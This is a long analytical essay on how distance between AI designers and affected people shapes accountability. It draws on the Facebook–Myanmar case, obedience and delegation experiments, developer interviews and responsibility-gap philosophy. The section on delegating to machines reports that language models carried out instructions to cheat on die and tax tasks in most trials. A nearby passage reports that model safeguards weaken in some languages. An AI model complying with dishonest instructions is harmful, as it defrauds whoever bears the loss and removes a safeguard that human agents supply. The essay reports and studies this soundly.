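Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the sources for four, and one had the wrong status. Coverage is a bigger weakness than accuracy. The searches were in English and started from 36 large model developers, so the map is densest around those companies and thinner towards the hospitals and benefits offices at the other end. It leaves out private deals. It also includes only organisations, so the cleaner would not appear on it even if every company in her case did.

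### Where developers place the responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, along with four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

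They placed responsibility differently depending on their position in the supply chain. One person who made general-purpose tools compared the work to building a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath it, and thought the client who deployed the service was responsible for any bias. A technical lead closer to the users, at a company that sold virtual-reality services to defence clients, was glad that programme managers acted as a buffer between the engineers and the customers. He worried more about Facebook, which made the company's headsets and which he did not trust.

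Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity is useful because nobody could build a large system while thinking about all of it at once. But it also encourages engineers to treat the people beyond their own part as outside their job. Growth has a similar effect. One interviewee knew all the current clients of his company's framework, but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000.

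The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because they covered only 27 people, all but one of them men and some of them existing contacts of the researchers. The interviewees were also partly right. The translation engineer's client does know more than he does about which documents it will translate and for whom. His argument fails only if the client cannot detect the bias or assumes that he has already dealt with it.

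Some interviewees behaved differently. A client asked one woman's team to track garment workers' movements by video. She looked through the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Another interviewee wanted his employer to tell him where his software was being used and for what purpose. The obstacle for people like him was a lack of information, which a company could supply.

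### Why a system that works in one place fails in another

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues described a "portability trap", the mistake of assuming that a solution designed for one social setting will work, and do no harm, in another. Programmers are especially likely to make it because they are trained to value reusable code, which they write by removing whatever is specific to one place. But local detail often determines whether a prediction is accurate and whether people there consider it fair.

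The original scoring model at the benefits office shows how this happens. Suppose that in the three towns that supplied the old files, most people worked regular factory shifts. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 showed uneven income, and 40 of those contained errors. A model that flagged uneven income was right 40 per cent of the time. The new city depends on tourism, and 300 claims in 1,000 show uneven income, but still only 40 of those contain errors. The same rule is now right about 13 per cent of the time, and it flags 260 honest claimants instead of 60. The software has not changed, and tests on files from the old towns would still give the old result.

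The company could measure that difference with a sample of local files and adjust the model, much as hospitals need their own thresholds for Epic's sepsis alerts. Differences in values are harder to adjust for. One city may prefer to overpay a few families rather than suspend an honest one, while another prefers the reverse, and the company can't determine which is right from past claims.

### Facebook in Myanmar

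The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. From August 2017 the country's security forces killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In the years before, Facebook had carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya. The company, now called Meta, both designed and ran the platform, so no reseller or contract hid the results from its staff. But distance and language separated the staff from the Rohingya.

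Facebook mattered more in Myanmar than in most countries. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) reports an estimated 20 million users in a population of 50 million. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar wrote in 2018 that, for most users, Facebook was the internet.

The most detailed account of Facebook's design decisions is Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which draws on interviews and leaked internal documents. Facebook ranked posts to maximise engagement (reactions, comments and shares) because engaged users stay longer and see more advertisements. Amnesty International argues that this favoured inflammatory posts. In 2016 the company also brought a scheme to Myanmar that paid publishers for clicks and views on their articles. Legitimate news media ran six of the ten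 websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, but only two by 2017 and none by 2018.

Even local activists who knew the country well and understood the hatred there could not see how Facebook's ranking system worked, and its effect surprised them. In July 2014 a false rape accusation against two Muslim men spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Afterwards the company helped the activists by issuing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could attach to hateful posts. According to one of the people involved, the ranking system counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed the post to more people.

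Meta had very few people who could read what its users in Myanmar wrote. In mid-2014 its staff admitted that a single Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, was covering the country. Meta has never disclosed how many it had during the violence of 2017, though it said it had hired dozens more by mid-2018.

It also received many warnings:

- In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a technology group in Myanmar, raised hate speech with a Facebook policy director at a conference in Azerbaijan.
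- In March 2015 Matt Schissler, an academic based in Yangon, gave a presentation at the company's headquarters in California. An employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he answered that it was a real possibility.
- In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff that Facebook might play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017.
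- In June 2017 company representatives told Victoire Rio, Madden's colleague, that they reviewed users' reports within six hours on average. Her group ran a test. Of the posts that received any review, the large majority waited more than 48 hours.

In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission told journalists that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's written report was more cautious, calling the role of social media significant and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", but naming the military as the main perpetrator. The mission also wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for Myanmar. Amnesty International recounts that the investigators had tried Facebook's reporting system themselves. They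 had seen a post against a man accused of helping them, with users calling for his death in the comments, and reported it four times. Each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. The post was removed several weeks later, after the investigators turned to a contact inside the company.

Facebook responded on the day the mission published its findings. It admitted it had been "too slow to act", according to *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. It also banned the army's commander-in-chief, the military's television network, and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers, as CyberScoop reported.

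In November 2018 Facebook published a human rights assessment that it had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Dave (2018), in *Facebook says human rights report shows it should do more in Myanmar*, lists the main recommendations, which were to enforce the content rules more strictly, talk more with officials and civil society, and publish regular data. Facebook (2018) accepted that before that year it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had reported an admission of fault, while the assessment gave a different picture. Amnesty International cites other critics, who complained that the assessment ignored the ranking system. This complaint is more serious, because the ranking affected every post, while moderation deals with posts one at a time.

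Amnesty International concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its systems from amplifying hatred, Meta replied that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since then. It would not discuss the earlier period because of pending lawsuits.

The evidence that the company moderated badly and ignored warnings is very strong, and the company has conceded much of it. The evidence that its ranking spread hatred is thinner. An internal study from 2016 attributed 64 per cent of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendations, but its best-known findings concern Germany. Another document shows that automatic recommendations produced more than 70 per cent of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom the company had already banned, but that was in 2020. Nobody outside the company has been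 able to measure how much further the ranking spread hatred in Myanmar in 2017, let alone how much violence resulted. The state had stigmatised the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived.

Distance explains part of the failure. Madden remarked that a threat against a journalist could go viral before anyone at headquarters had woken up. But by 2015, people who worked in Myanmar had described the danger in person at headquarters. Schissler recalled that during the Mandalay riots, the company had not answered activists' messages that people were being killed. When the government blocked Facebook and he wrote to a contact about it, he got a reply at once. This is one man's account, but it suggests that the company responded faster to losing users than to reports that people were in danger.

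### Distance by language

A user in Yangon gets an answer from a model on a server in Oregon almost as fast as a user in Seattle does, so physical distance now has little effect on the service. Language still matters, because developers have far more text and testers in some languages than in others.

Hate speech in Burmese remained a problem for Facebook long after 2017. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese, each containing hate speech against the Rohingya that the UN mission had already documented. Facebook approved all eight, according to Amnesty International. Eight is a small sample, but these advertisements should have been among the easiest to catch.

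Language models show similar gaps. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), by Xuan, Yang and colleagues, put the same 11,829 exam questions to 36 models in 29 languages. The models did well in widely used languages and clearly worse in those with little training text, with gaps of up to 24.3 per cent. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), government institutes led by Singapore's tested the safety of two openly available models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automatic graders. A developer who relies on such graders may therefore not notice if a model is less safe in Telugu.

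Models have improved a great deal since those tests, so the gaps may have narrowed, but a provider would need to test each language to know. If it ran 10,000 test conversations without a failure and 50 of them were in Burmese, the failure rate in Burmese could, by the rule of three, be as high as about 6 per cent, which is 200 times the upper bound for all the conversations together. That figure is too pessimistic if good behaviour in English carries over to Burmese. It partly does, but the provider cannot tell how far without more conversations in Burmese.

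### What intermediaries can catch

The Myanmar case suggests that organisations between designers and the people affected can help. Facebook had no commercial partner there whose own business depended on knowing the country. Local groups with no formal role recognised the danger, and they did without pay much of what a good intermediary does: they read the posts, explained the politics and tracked how long the company took to respond.

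Intermediaries with more authority have done better. When Michigan's nurses complained about false alarms, the hospital paused the alerts without waiting for Epic to change anything. The technical lead who sold virtual-reality services told Widder and Nafus that his company always vetted its customers to some degree, which is more than the maker of a free software library can do. In the benefits office, a caseworker allowed to restore a payment after reading the original letter could help the cleaner the same day.

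But local knowledge can come with local prejudice, and the Dutch officials in the Eindhoven case acted on their suspicions without any software. Local corrections can also hide a fault from the software company. If caseworkers quietly fix 50 bad summaries a month, the company thinks its customer is satisfied and keeps selling the same assistant to other offices, where the staff may have less time to read the letters. For the company to learn of the fault, the office would have to record each correction and send it the records, with the claimants' names removed. The office gains little from this work, so the company may have to ask for the records in the contract or pay for them.

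## Does distance change how designers judge their work?

A record of a fault is useful only if the people who receive it care enough to act on it. The worry about moral distance is that designers care less about people they never meet. Experiments can test this, and several have come close, but their results conflict.

### The claim and its proposed remedy

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) give the fullest version of the claim for AI in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*. They build on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that bureaucracy and technology can hide victims from the people whose work harms them. They argue that AI adds two kinds of distance. Proximity distance is separation in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance arises when staff defer to their superiors or to the machine, when each person handles a small part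 of a complex process, and when people follow general principles so rigidly that they stop looking at the individual case. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin call this last habit principlism.

All of these could have been present at the company that built the benefits office's scoring model. Place, time and local ways of earning a living separated its staff from the cleaner. They also had a manager's deadline to meet, and each built one piece of the model. They may even have been proud that the model applied one rule to everybody, although that rule penalises people whose hours vary.

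Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's main example is Amazon, which they say rates its delivery drivers by algorithm and fires them automatically by email. A human supervisor might have driven the same routes and would have to speak to a driver before firing him. When software does the rating and firing, nobody at the company has to learn why a driver was late. The example fits deployers better than designers, since designers would not have met the drivers anyway.

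They also separate moral distance from moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that they are doing no harm. A designer who has never heard of the cleaner needs information, but information may not help a colleague who has heard of her and decided that she doesn't count.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin propose the ethics of care as a remedy. This theory, developed in the 1980s by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, starts from the needs and relationships of particular people and gives less weight to impartial principles. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin draw on it to argue that developers should consider four things: how people depend on one another, their circumstances, their vulnerabilities, and whether they have a voice in the decision. A university's admissions model, for instance, may account for a student's low grades but not for a sick parent at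 home. They offer the four ideas as an addition to other ethical theories and do not want developers to use them as a checklist.

The paper is conceptual and presents no measurements, so it cannot show that AI makes anyone care less. Its remedy is also hard to apply to large numbers of people. Someone who sets one threshold for 40,000 claims cannot attend to each claimant, although the company could meet a few dozen of them and make it easy for the rest to object. Distance also has advantages, as Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept, because a designer who knows none of the claimants has no favourites among them.

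### Shocks at four distances

The best-known evidence that distance weakens concern comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose experiments at Yale in the early 1960s Bauman relied on. Milgram described them in full in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told each participant to punish a "learner" for wrong answers with electric shocks, which rose in steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram tried four distances, with 40 participants at each:

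- The learner sat in another room and made no sound except for pounding on the wall at 300 volts. Here 65 per cent of participants went on to 450 volts.
- The learner sat in another room, but participants could hear him complain and shout. The figure was 62.5 per cent.
- The learner sat in the same room: 40 per cent.
- The participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock: 30 per cent.

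Obedience fell by more than half from one end of the series to the other. But hearing shouts through the wall made almost no difference (25 people obeyed to the end instead of 26), which suggests that complaints alone may not change a distant designer's mind.

Another of Milgram's variations is closer to the work of a software team. The participant only read out the questions, while another actor pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end. This bureaucratic distance had at least as strong an effect as a wall between participant and victim.

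Later researchers have challenged what these numbers mean. Gina Perry, a psychologist who listened to the recordings in Yale's archives, reported in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) that the experimenter often left his script to press people who wanted to stop, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis of the participants' own answers, Perry and colleagues found that those who believed in the shocks tended to stop sooner. It is easier to doubt the pain of a man in another room, so some of the effect of distance may have been disbelief rather than indifference. Distance could still be harmful in that case, because a designer who has never seen a suspended claim may likewise doubt that it hurts anyone much.

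The pattern in Milgram's data holds up when his conditions are pooled. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, in *Meta-Milgram* (2014), combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 44 per cent obeyed fully. Obedience was related to both the distance to the learner and the indirectness of the participant's role. However, every participant had to decide within an hour, with an authority figure urging them to continue, whereas designers usually have weeks to think and colleagues to ask.

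### What drone crews see

Studies of US Air Force crews who fly armed drones from bases thousands of miles away suggest that physical distance does not remove concern. Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from deployment, but the drone operators faced no physical danger in their work. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for differences such as age and past deployments, the two groups had similar rates of mental health diagnoses.

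Air Force surveys found that long hours and rotating shifts also wore crews down, so some of this distress has nothing to do with killing. Distress doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since a crew can feel terrible about a strike and still carry it out.

In a 2013 paper on drones, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that fighting through a screen hides the opponent's face and makes killing easier, which is the argument Villegas-Galaviz and Martin cite. He also argued that surveillance cameras partly reverse this effect and might keep crews morally involved, because a crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children, and then see what the missile did. On this account, distance in miles matters less than how much a person sees. The designers of the scoring model see nothing of the cleaner's life, though they are far closer to her than a crew in Nevada is to its target.

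### Asking a machine to lie

Designers also differ from drone crews in that they tell a machine what to do and it acts later. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructing a machine makes people less honest. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point that they, or a machine acting for them, reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

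| Who reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three data sets to train it on: honest, partly inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Where to set a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

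In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine.

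The lowest figure, 15 per cent, is close to what chance would produce. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so a participant who set the dial at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of landing on it. With three data sets, the chance was 33 per cent. This difference in how honesty was measured explains part of the gap between the groups, but not all of it, because the main findings held when the team compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

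The groups differed in how plainly participants had to spell out the lie, while all were equally remote from whoever lost money because of it. That difference may be more relevant to designers than distance, because much of their work is choosing data and setting objectives. A product manager who would refuse to write "suspend people with irregular hours" might happily choose the objective "recover as much money as possible", even if training then produced a system that suspended those same people.

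The same research gives less support to the idea that using a machine in itself makes people more dishonest. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human agents about as often as machines. In a version where taxes went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they told human agents to declare.

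The difference in what the agents did was much larger. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax version and 95 per cent in the die version. Today's models are much more advanced, so the rates may have changed. But a colleague's reluctance to carry out a bad instruction is a safeguard that an organisation can lose when it hands the colleague's work to a machine.

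### Planning ahead can make people fairer

Other experiments found the opposite effect. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had 197 people divide 20 lottery tickets with a stranger. In one game the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, and in another the proposer kept their share even if the stranger rejected the offer. Some participants made the offer directly and others programmed a computer agent to make it. Those who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.22 tickets, compared with 6.39 for those who made the offer directly.

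In a second experiment, 198 people received very unfair offers of two or three tickets out of 20. People who had programmed an agent felt more distant from the other player, yet they accepted 39 per cent of these offers, against 62 per cent for people who answered directly. De Melo and colleagues count this as greater fairness because they define fairness as following the norm of an even split. But refusing a bad offer defends one's own share and doesn't show concern for anyone else. Only the offers people made bear on how designers treat others, and these differed by less than one ticket between the two groups, with a p-value of 0.043, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

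The first experiment also found an effect in the other direction. Participants offered 7.27 tickets to a person who answered directly, but 6.34 to a person represented by a computer agent. Designers are in both situations, since they decide in advance and see the people affected only as records in a file. The two effects are about the same size, so they might cancel out.

Planning ahead can make people fairer because they have to decide how to answer every possible offer. The easiest way to keep those answers consistent is to adopt a rule, often a social norm such as splitting evenly, whereas someone responding to a single offer can go by mood. Economists call collecting answers in advance the strategy method, and a review of earlier ultimatum games, which de Melo and colleagues cite, found that it raised the offers people made. In their own third experiment, people who committed to their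 answers beforehand without a computer agent showed the same concern for fairness as people who programmed one, so planning seems to matter more than using an agent.

The same team found a similar effect with simulated self-driving cars, in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four and chose whether to switch on the air conditioning in a stopped car or leave it off, which was better for the environment. People who programmed the car beforehand cooperated more than people who decided on the spot. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that this held whatever their social values. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming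 Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, the researchers had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish. Their explanation for the result is that an immediate selfish reward, like cool air, is less tempting when people decide in advance.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, by another team, reaches a similar conclusion using a game about avoiding a shared loss. The paper contrasts this with an older experiment in which people who delegated to other humans tended to pick the agents who would give away the least.

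Planning ahead doesn't guarantee good conduct, though. Participants who wrote rules for Köbis and colleagues' machine also had to decide in advance, for all six faces of the die, and their honesty fell by 20 percentage points. This may be because lying about a die took money only from the research budget, whereas a mean offer left another player with fewer tickets, but nobody has tested that explanation directly. People's instructions can also change with experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that after dealing with an artificial agent, people often changed which negotiating tactics and norms they endorsed, sometimes dramatically.

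Someone who sets a benefits threshold gets some of the advantages of planning, because no angry claimant is waiting at the counter and the choice has to make sense for 40,000 claims at once. But designers have their own temptations, such as a release date or a contract that pays for money recovered. These are strongest while designers are making their decisions, so deciding early doesn't weaken them.

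### What developers say about themselves

Studies of actual developers rely on interviews, which can record attitudes but cannot isolate what caused them. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 mostly senior scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. The interviews predate the chatbots that brought AI to the general public, so they are best read as a record of attitudes at that time.

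Some interviewees disclaimed responsibility for what happened after they finished their work. One said a system's performance ten years on is "not under our control" and that developers shouldn't really care about it. But another held the creator of a technology as responsible as the people who decide how to use it. Their distance from the consequences was presumably similar, so distance alone cannot explain the disagreement.

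Others said they had lost control over the outcome of their work but still cared about it. One had written careful warnings about the limits of some data and expected users to ignore them. Another had built a system to rank options by criteria agreed with a client, but the client then used different criteria to decide. These developers are easy to confuse with people who don't care, because both say they can't control the outcome.

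Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews. Human-centred values, such as respect for people's rights and diversity, came up in only three, mainly in connection with projects that developers had created with Indigenous groups. In those projects, the affected people worked with the developers and insisted on benefiting from the process as well as the result. This is the most suggestive result here that contact with affected people influences designers' judgement, and it is what the ethics of care would predict. But developers who already cared about these values may have chosen those projects, and three interviews are very few.

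Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, brought together existing studies of how developers see their own moral role. A news summary, Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), puts the number at 12 and lists four excuses that developers give:

- Intention: they answer only for the use they had in mind.
- Ignorance: they could not have known how people would use the system.
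- Compulsion: the organisation told them to do it.
- Inevitability: some harm always comes with progress.

Whether any of these pleas morally excuses someone is a separate question from how distance affects concern. Designers can more easily plead that they did not intend or know about a harm when other people, far away, use the system. Compulsion comes from hierarchy, which Villegas-Galaviz and Martin count as bureaucratic distance, and it can arise even when the affected people are nearby. The plea that a harm was inevitable has little to do with distance, since a surgeon could say the same about complications.

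In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their technical role, but lack colleagues who can scrutinise the ethics of their choices, and often work in places where it is hard to act on their concerns. According to Devdiscourse, some quietly resisted by writing deliberately poor code for products they thought unethical. In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin (2024) names similar obstacles, including narrow technical roles, little time for reflection, and rewards for profit and prestige. This fits with Widder and Nafus's interviews, in which developers acknowledged the harms of AI but thought someone else should deal with them. If these accounts are right, the way developers' work is organised is a bigger problem than a lack of feeling for distant people. But the interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics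 and had good reason to present themselves well.

No experiment has yet combined professional designers, a real product and the people it affects. Milgram's participants, Köbis and colleagues' die-rollers and de Melo and colleagues' players were not professional designers, and their decisions did not go into a product. The interviewed developers build real systems, but nobody varied their distance from the people affected and measured whether their decisions changed. A provider could run such an experiment at little cost. Before setting a threshold like the benefits office's 70, half of its teams would spend a day with claimants whose payments had stopped, while the other half read a summary of the same cases. The provider would then compare the thresholds the teams chose and, a year later, the number of households each threshold had wrongly cut off.

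## Who is morally responsible when the consequences are remote?

What designers owe to distant people is an ethical question, separate from the psychological question of how much designers care about those people. A designer who never thinks about the cleaner may still be responsible for what happens to her.

### Jonas and the duty to foresee

The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984) mainly with environmental damage and genetic engineering in mind. He argued that earlier ethics assumed that an act's effects were close to it. The people an act could hurt were alive and nearby, ordinary good sense was enough to treat them properly, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant, well-performed act. The effects of modern technology reach across continents and generations, so good sense is no longer enough. Jonas concluded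 that people have a duty to know as much about the effects of their acts as the reach of those acts requires. Since their knowledge will always fall short, they also have a duty to admit what they don't know.

Jonas simplifies the history a little. The Babylonian code of Hammurabi, nearly 4,000 years old, ordered the death of a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner, which could happen years after the house was built. But Jonas's claim was about well-performed work, and a well-built house seldom harms people far away.

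Jonas also wanted people to give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a hopeful one. He was thinking of gambles with the survival of humanity, and the rule is of little use to a benefits office, where suspending payments and failing to catch errors both do harm. His more modest claim, that reach creates a duty to find out the consequences, applies well there. A clerk who decides one claim can rely on experience, but a company whose threshold settles 40,000 claims should test it first and keep testing it. Elke Schwarz argues similarly about weapons in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs. Schwarz would have people ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, as well as what would make a weapon lawful.

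### Four barriers, and a machine that overdosed six patients

Jonas was writing about duties before the event. Helen Nissenbaum was more concerned with what happens afterwards, when someone ought to step forward and answer for a harm. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some faulty action. In 1996 she described four barriers that computers put in the way of finding such people. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, restate them, with Nissenbaum as a co-author:

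- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose action caused the harm.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so no error looks like anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- Ownership without liability: companies own their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

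The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its software used no machine learning. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had fitted its earlier machines with hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. It left some of these out of the Therac-25, relied on software instead, and reused code from the older machines. One fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire a beam at X-ray strength without the metal target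 that normally absorbs most of it in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54". One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic messages, most unrelated to patient safety, that she had got used to them.

The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had the same software fault, but its interlocks blew a fuse before anyone was hurt. It took both the programmer's mistake and the engineers' decision to leave out those safeguards to injure the Therac-25 patients. Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person, and the case is the usual illustration of the problem of many hands.

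Shares of blame, unlike shares of compensation, don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Two people who each carelessly remove one of a machine's two safeguards can both be fully to blame for the accident that follows. When many people contribute to a harm, the difficulty of singling out one culprit is therefore a weak reason to conclude that no one is to blame.

The excuse about bugs is even weaker. Everyone in the trade knew that programs contain errors, even if perhaps nobody could have foreseen an operator correcting a typing mistake within eight seconds. The company's own 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded remaining software errors. If bugs are inevitable, a machine that can kill needs a safeguard that still works when one occurs.

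Nissenbaum's other two barriers, blaming the computer and ownership without liability, fit the Therac-25 less well. The manufacturer defended the computer instead of blaming it, and told one hospital that an overdose was impossible. Because the company sold a medical device, the US regulator could declare the machine defective in 1986 and demand repairs. Ownership without liability fits companies that sell only software better, and it is still common. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

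### What machine learning changes

Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses the kind of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and a fourth monitors it in use. Any of these groups may start from a model that another company trained through its own pipeline. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these pipelines as a solvable technical problem.

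AI agents may make it harder to determine who is responsible. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of the Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides one task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. That depends on whether anyone keeps the records. Most engineering teams have no record of their informal conversations, but subagents exchange messages that a company can store, and whether to store them is a design decision.

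The larger change is that errors in machine learning are easier to defend as unavoidable than software bugs were. Cooper and colleagues suggest that calling an error a bug may have been an obvious way to dodge blame in 1996, but a statistical method gets some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job. They imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that scores 94 per cent in tests. If it does as well in the clinic, its developers can say that the mistakes were expected, and if it does much worse, they can excuse the shortfall as a bug.

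A system that is 94 per cent accurate gives the wrong result to 600 of every 10,000 patients, and developers who publish the accuracy figure show that they know this. It is therefore odd for them to defend the errors by saying they were expected.

Nissenbaum compared making a scapegoat of a computer to blaming a bullet, which causes an injury but intends nothing. Experiments suggest that people blame computers anyway. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues worry that people will be even more inclined to blame a system that explains its own decisions. But a newer study, described in Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*, found that when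 it was unclear how two partners shared responsibility for a mistake, people held a human partner more responsible if the other partner was an AI than if it was a second human.

Both results can be true, since people can blame the machine and still blame the nearest person more. In either case, the blame tends to fall on someone or something other than the distant designer. In the second study, people blame the human working alongside the AI, as in a moral crumple zone.

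### The argument for a responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are responsible. Andreas Matthias made a bolder claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is that sometimes there is nobody to find. He was writing about machines that go on learning while in use. Their makers write the learning procedure, but not the rules that the machine ends up following. His argument runs roughly as follows:

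1. Control: it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could sufficiently predict and control it.
2. Learning: some machines change their own behaviour in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can sufficiently predict and control what they do.
3. No substitute: nobody else can either, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Conclusion: for some of the harms these machines cause, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

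Matthias expected the gap to grow, because such machines are too useful to give up.

New York City's MyCity chatbot looks like a case of this kind, whether or not it learned in use. It told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, according to Harvard Magazine, and nobody at City Hall wrote code for either answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. A few philosophers reject the third and would hold machines responsible in some reduced sense. Lima and colleagues report the usual objection, that punishing something that cannot suffer is meaningless. Most of the useful replies to the argument concern learning and control.

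#### Can nobody control a learning machine?

The learning premise treats control over a chatbot's individual answers and control over its deployment as the same thing. Although City Hall could not control which wrong answers the chatbot would give, it could control whether the chatbot gave legal advice at all, whether it was confined to quoting published rules, and how long it stayed online after the first complaint.

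Johannes Himmelreich made a similar point about weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and he rejects that assumption. A commander may be responsible for what soldiers do by virtue of being in command, even without aiming each soldier's rifle. The comparison is weaker for designers, because they have most of their control before release and are rarely in command when the harm occurs.

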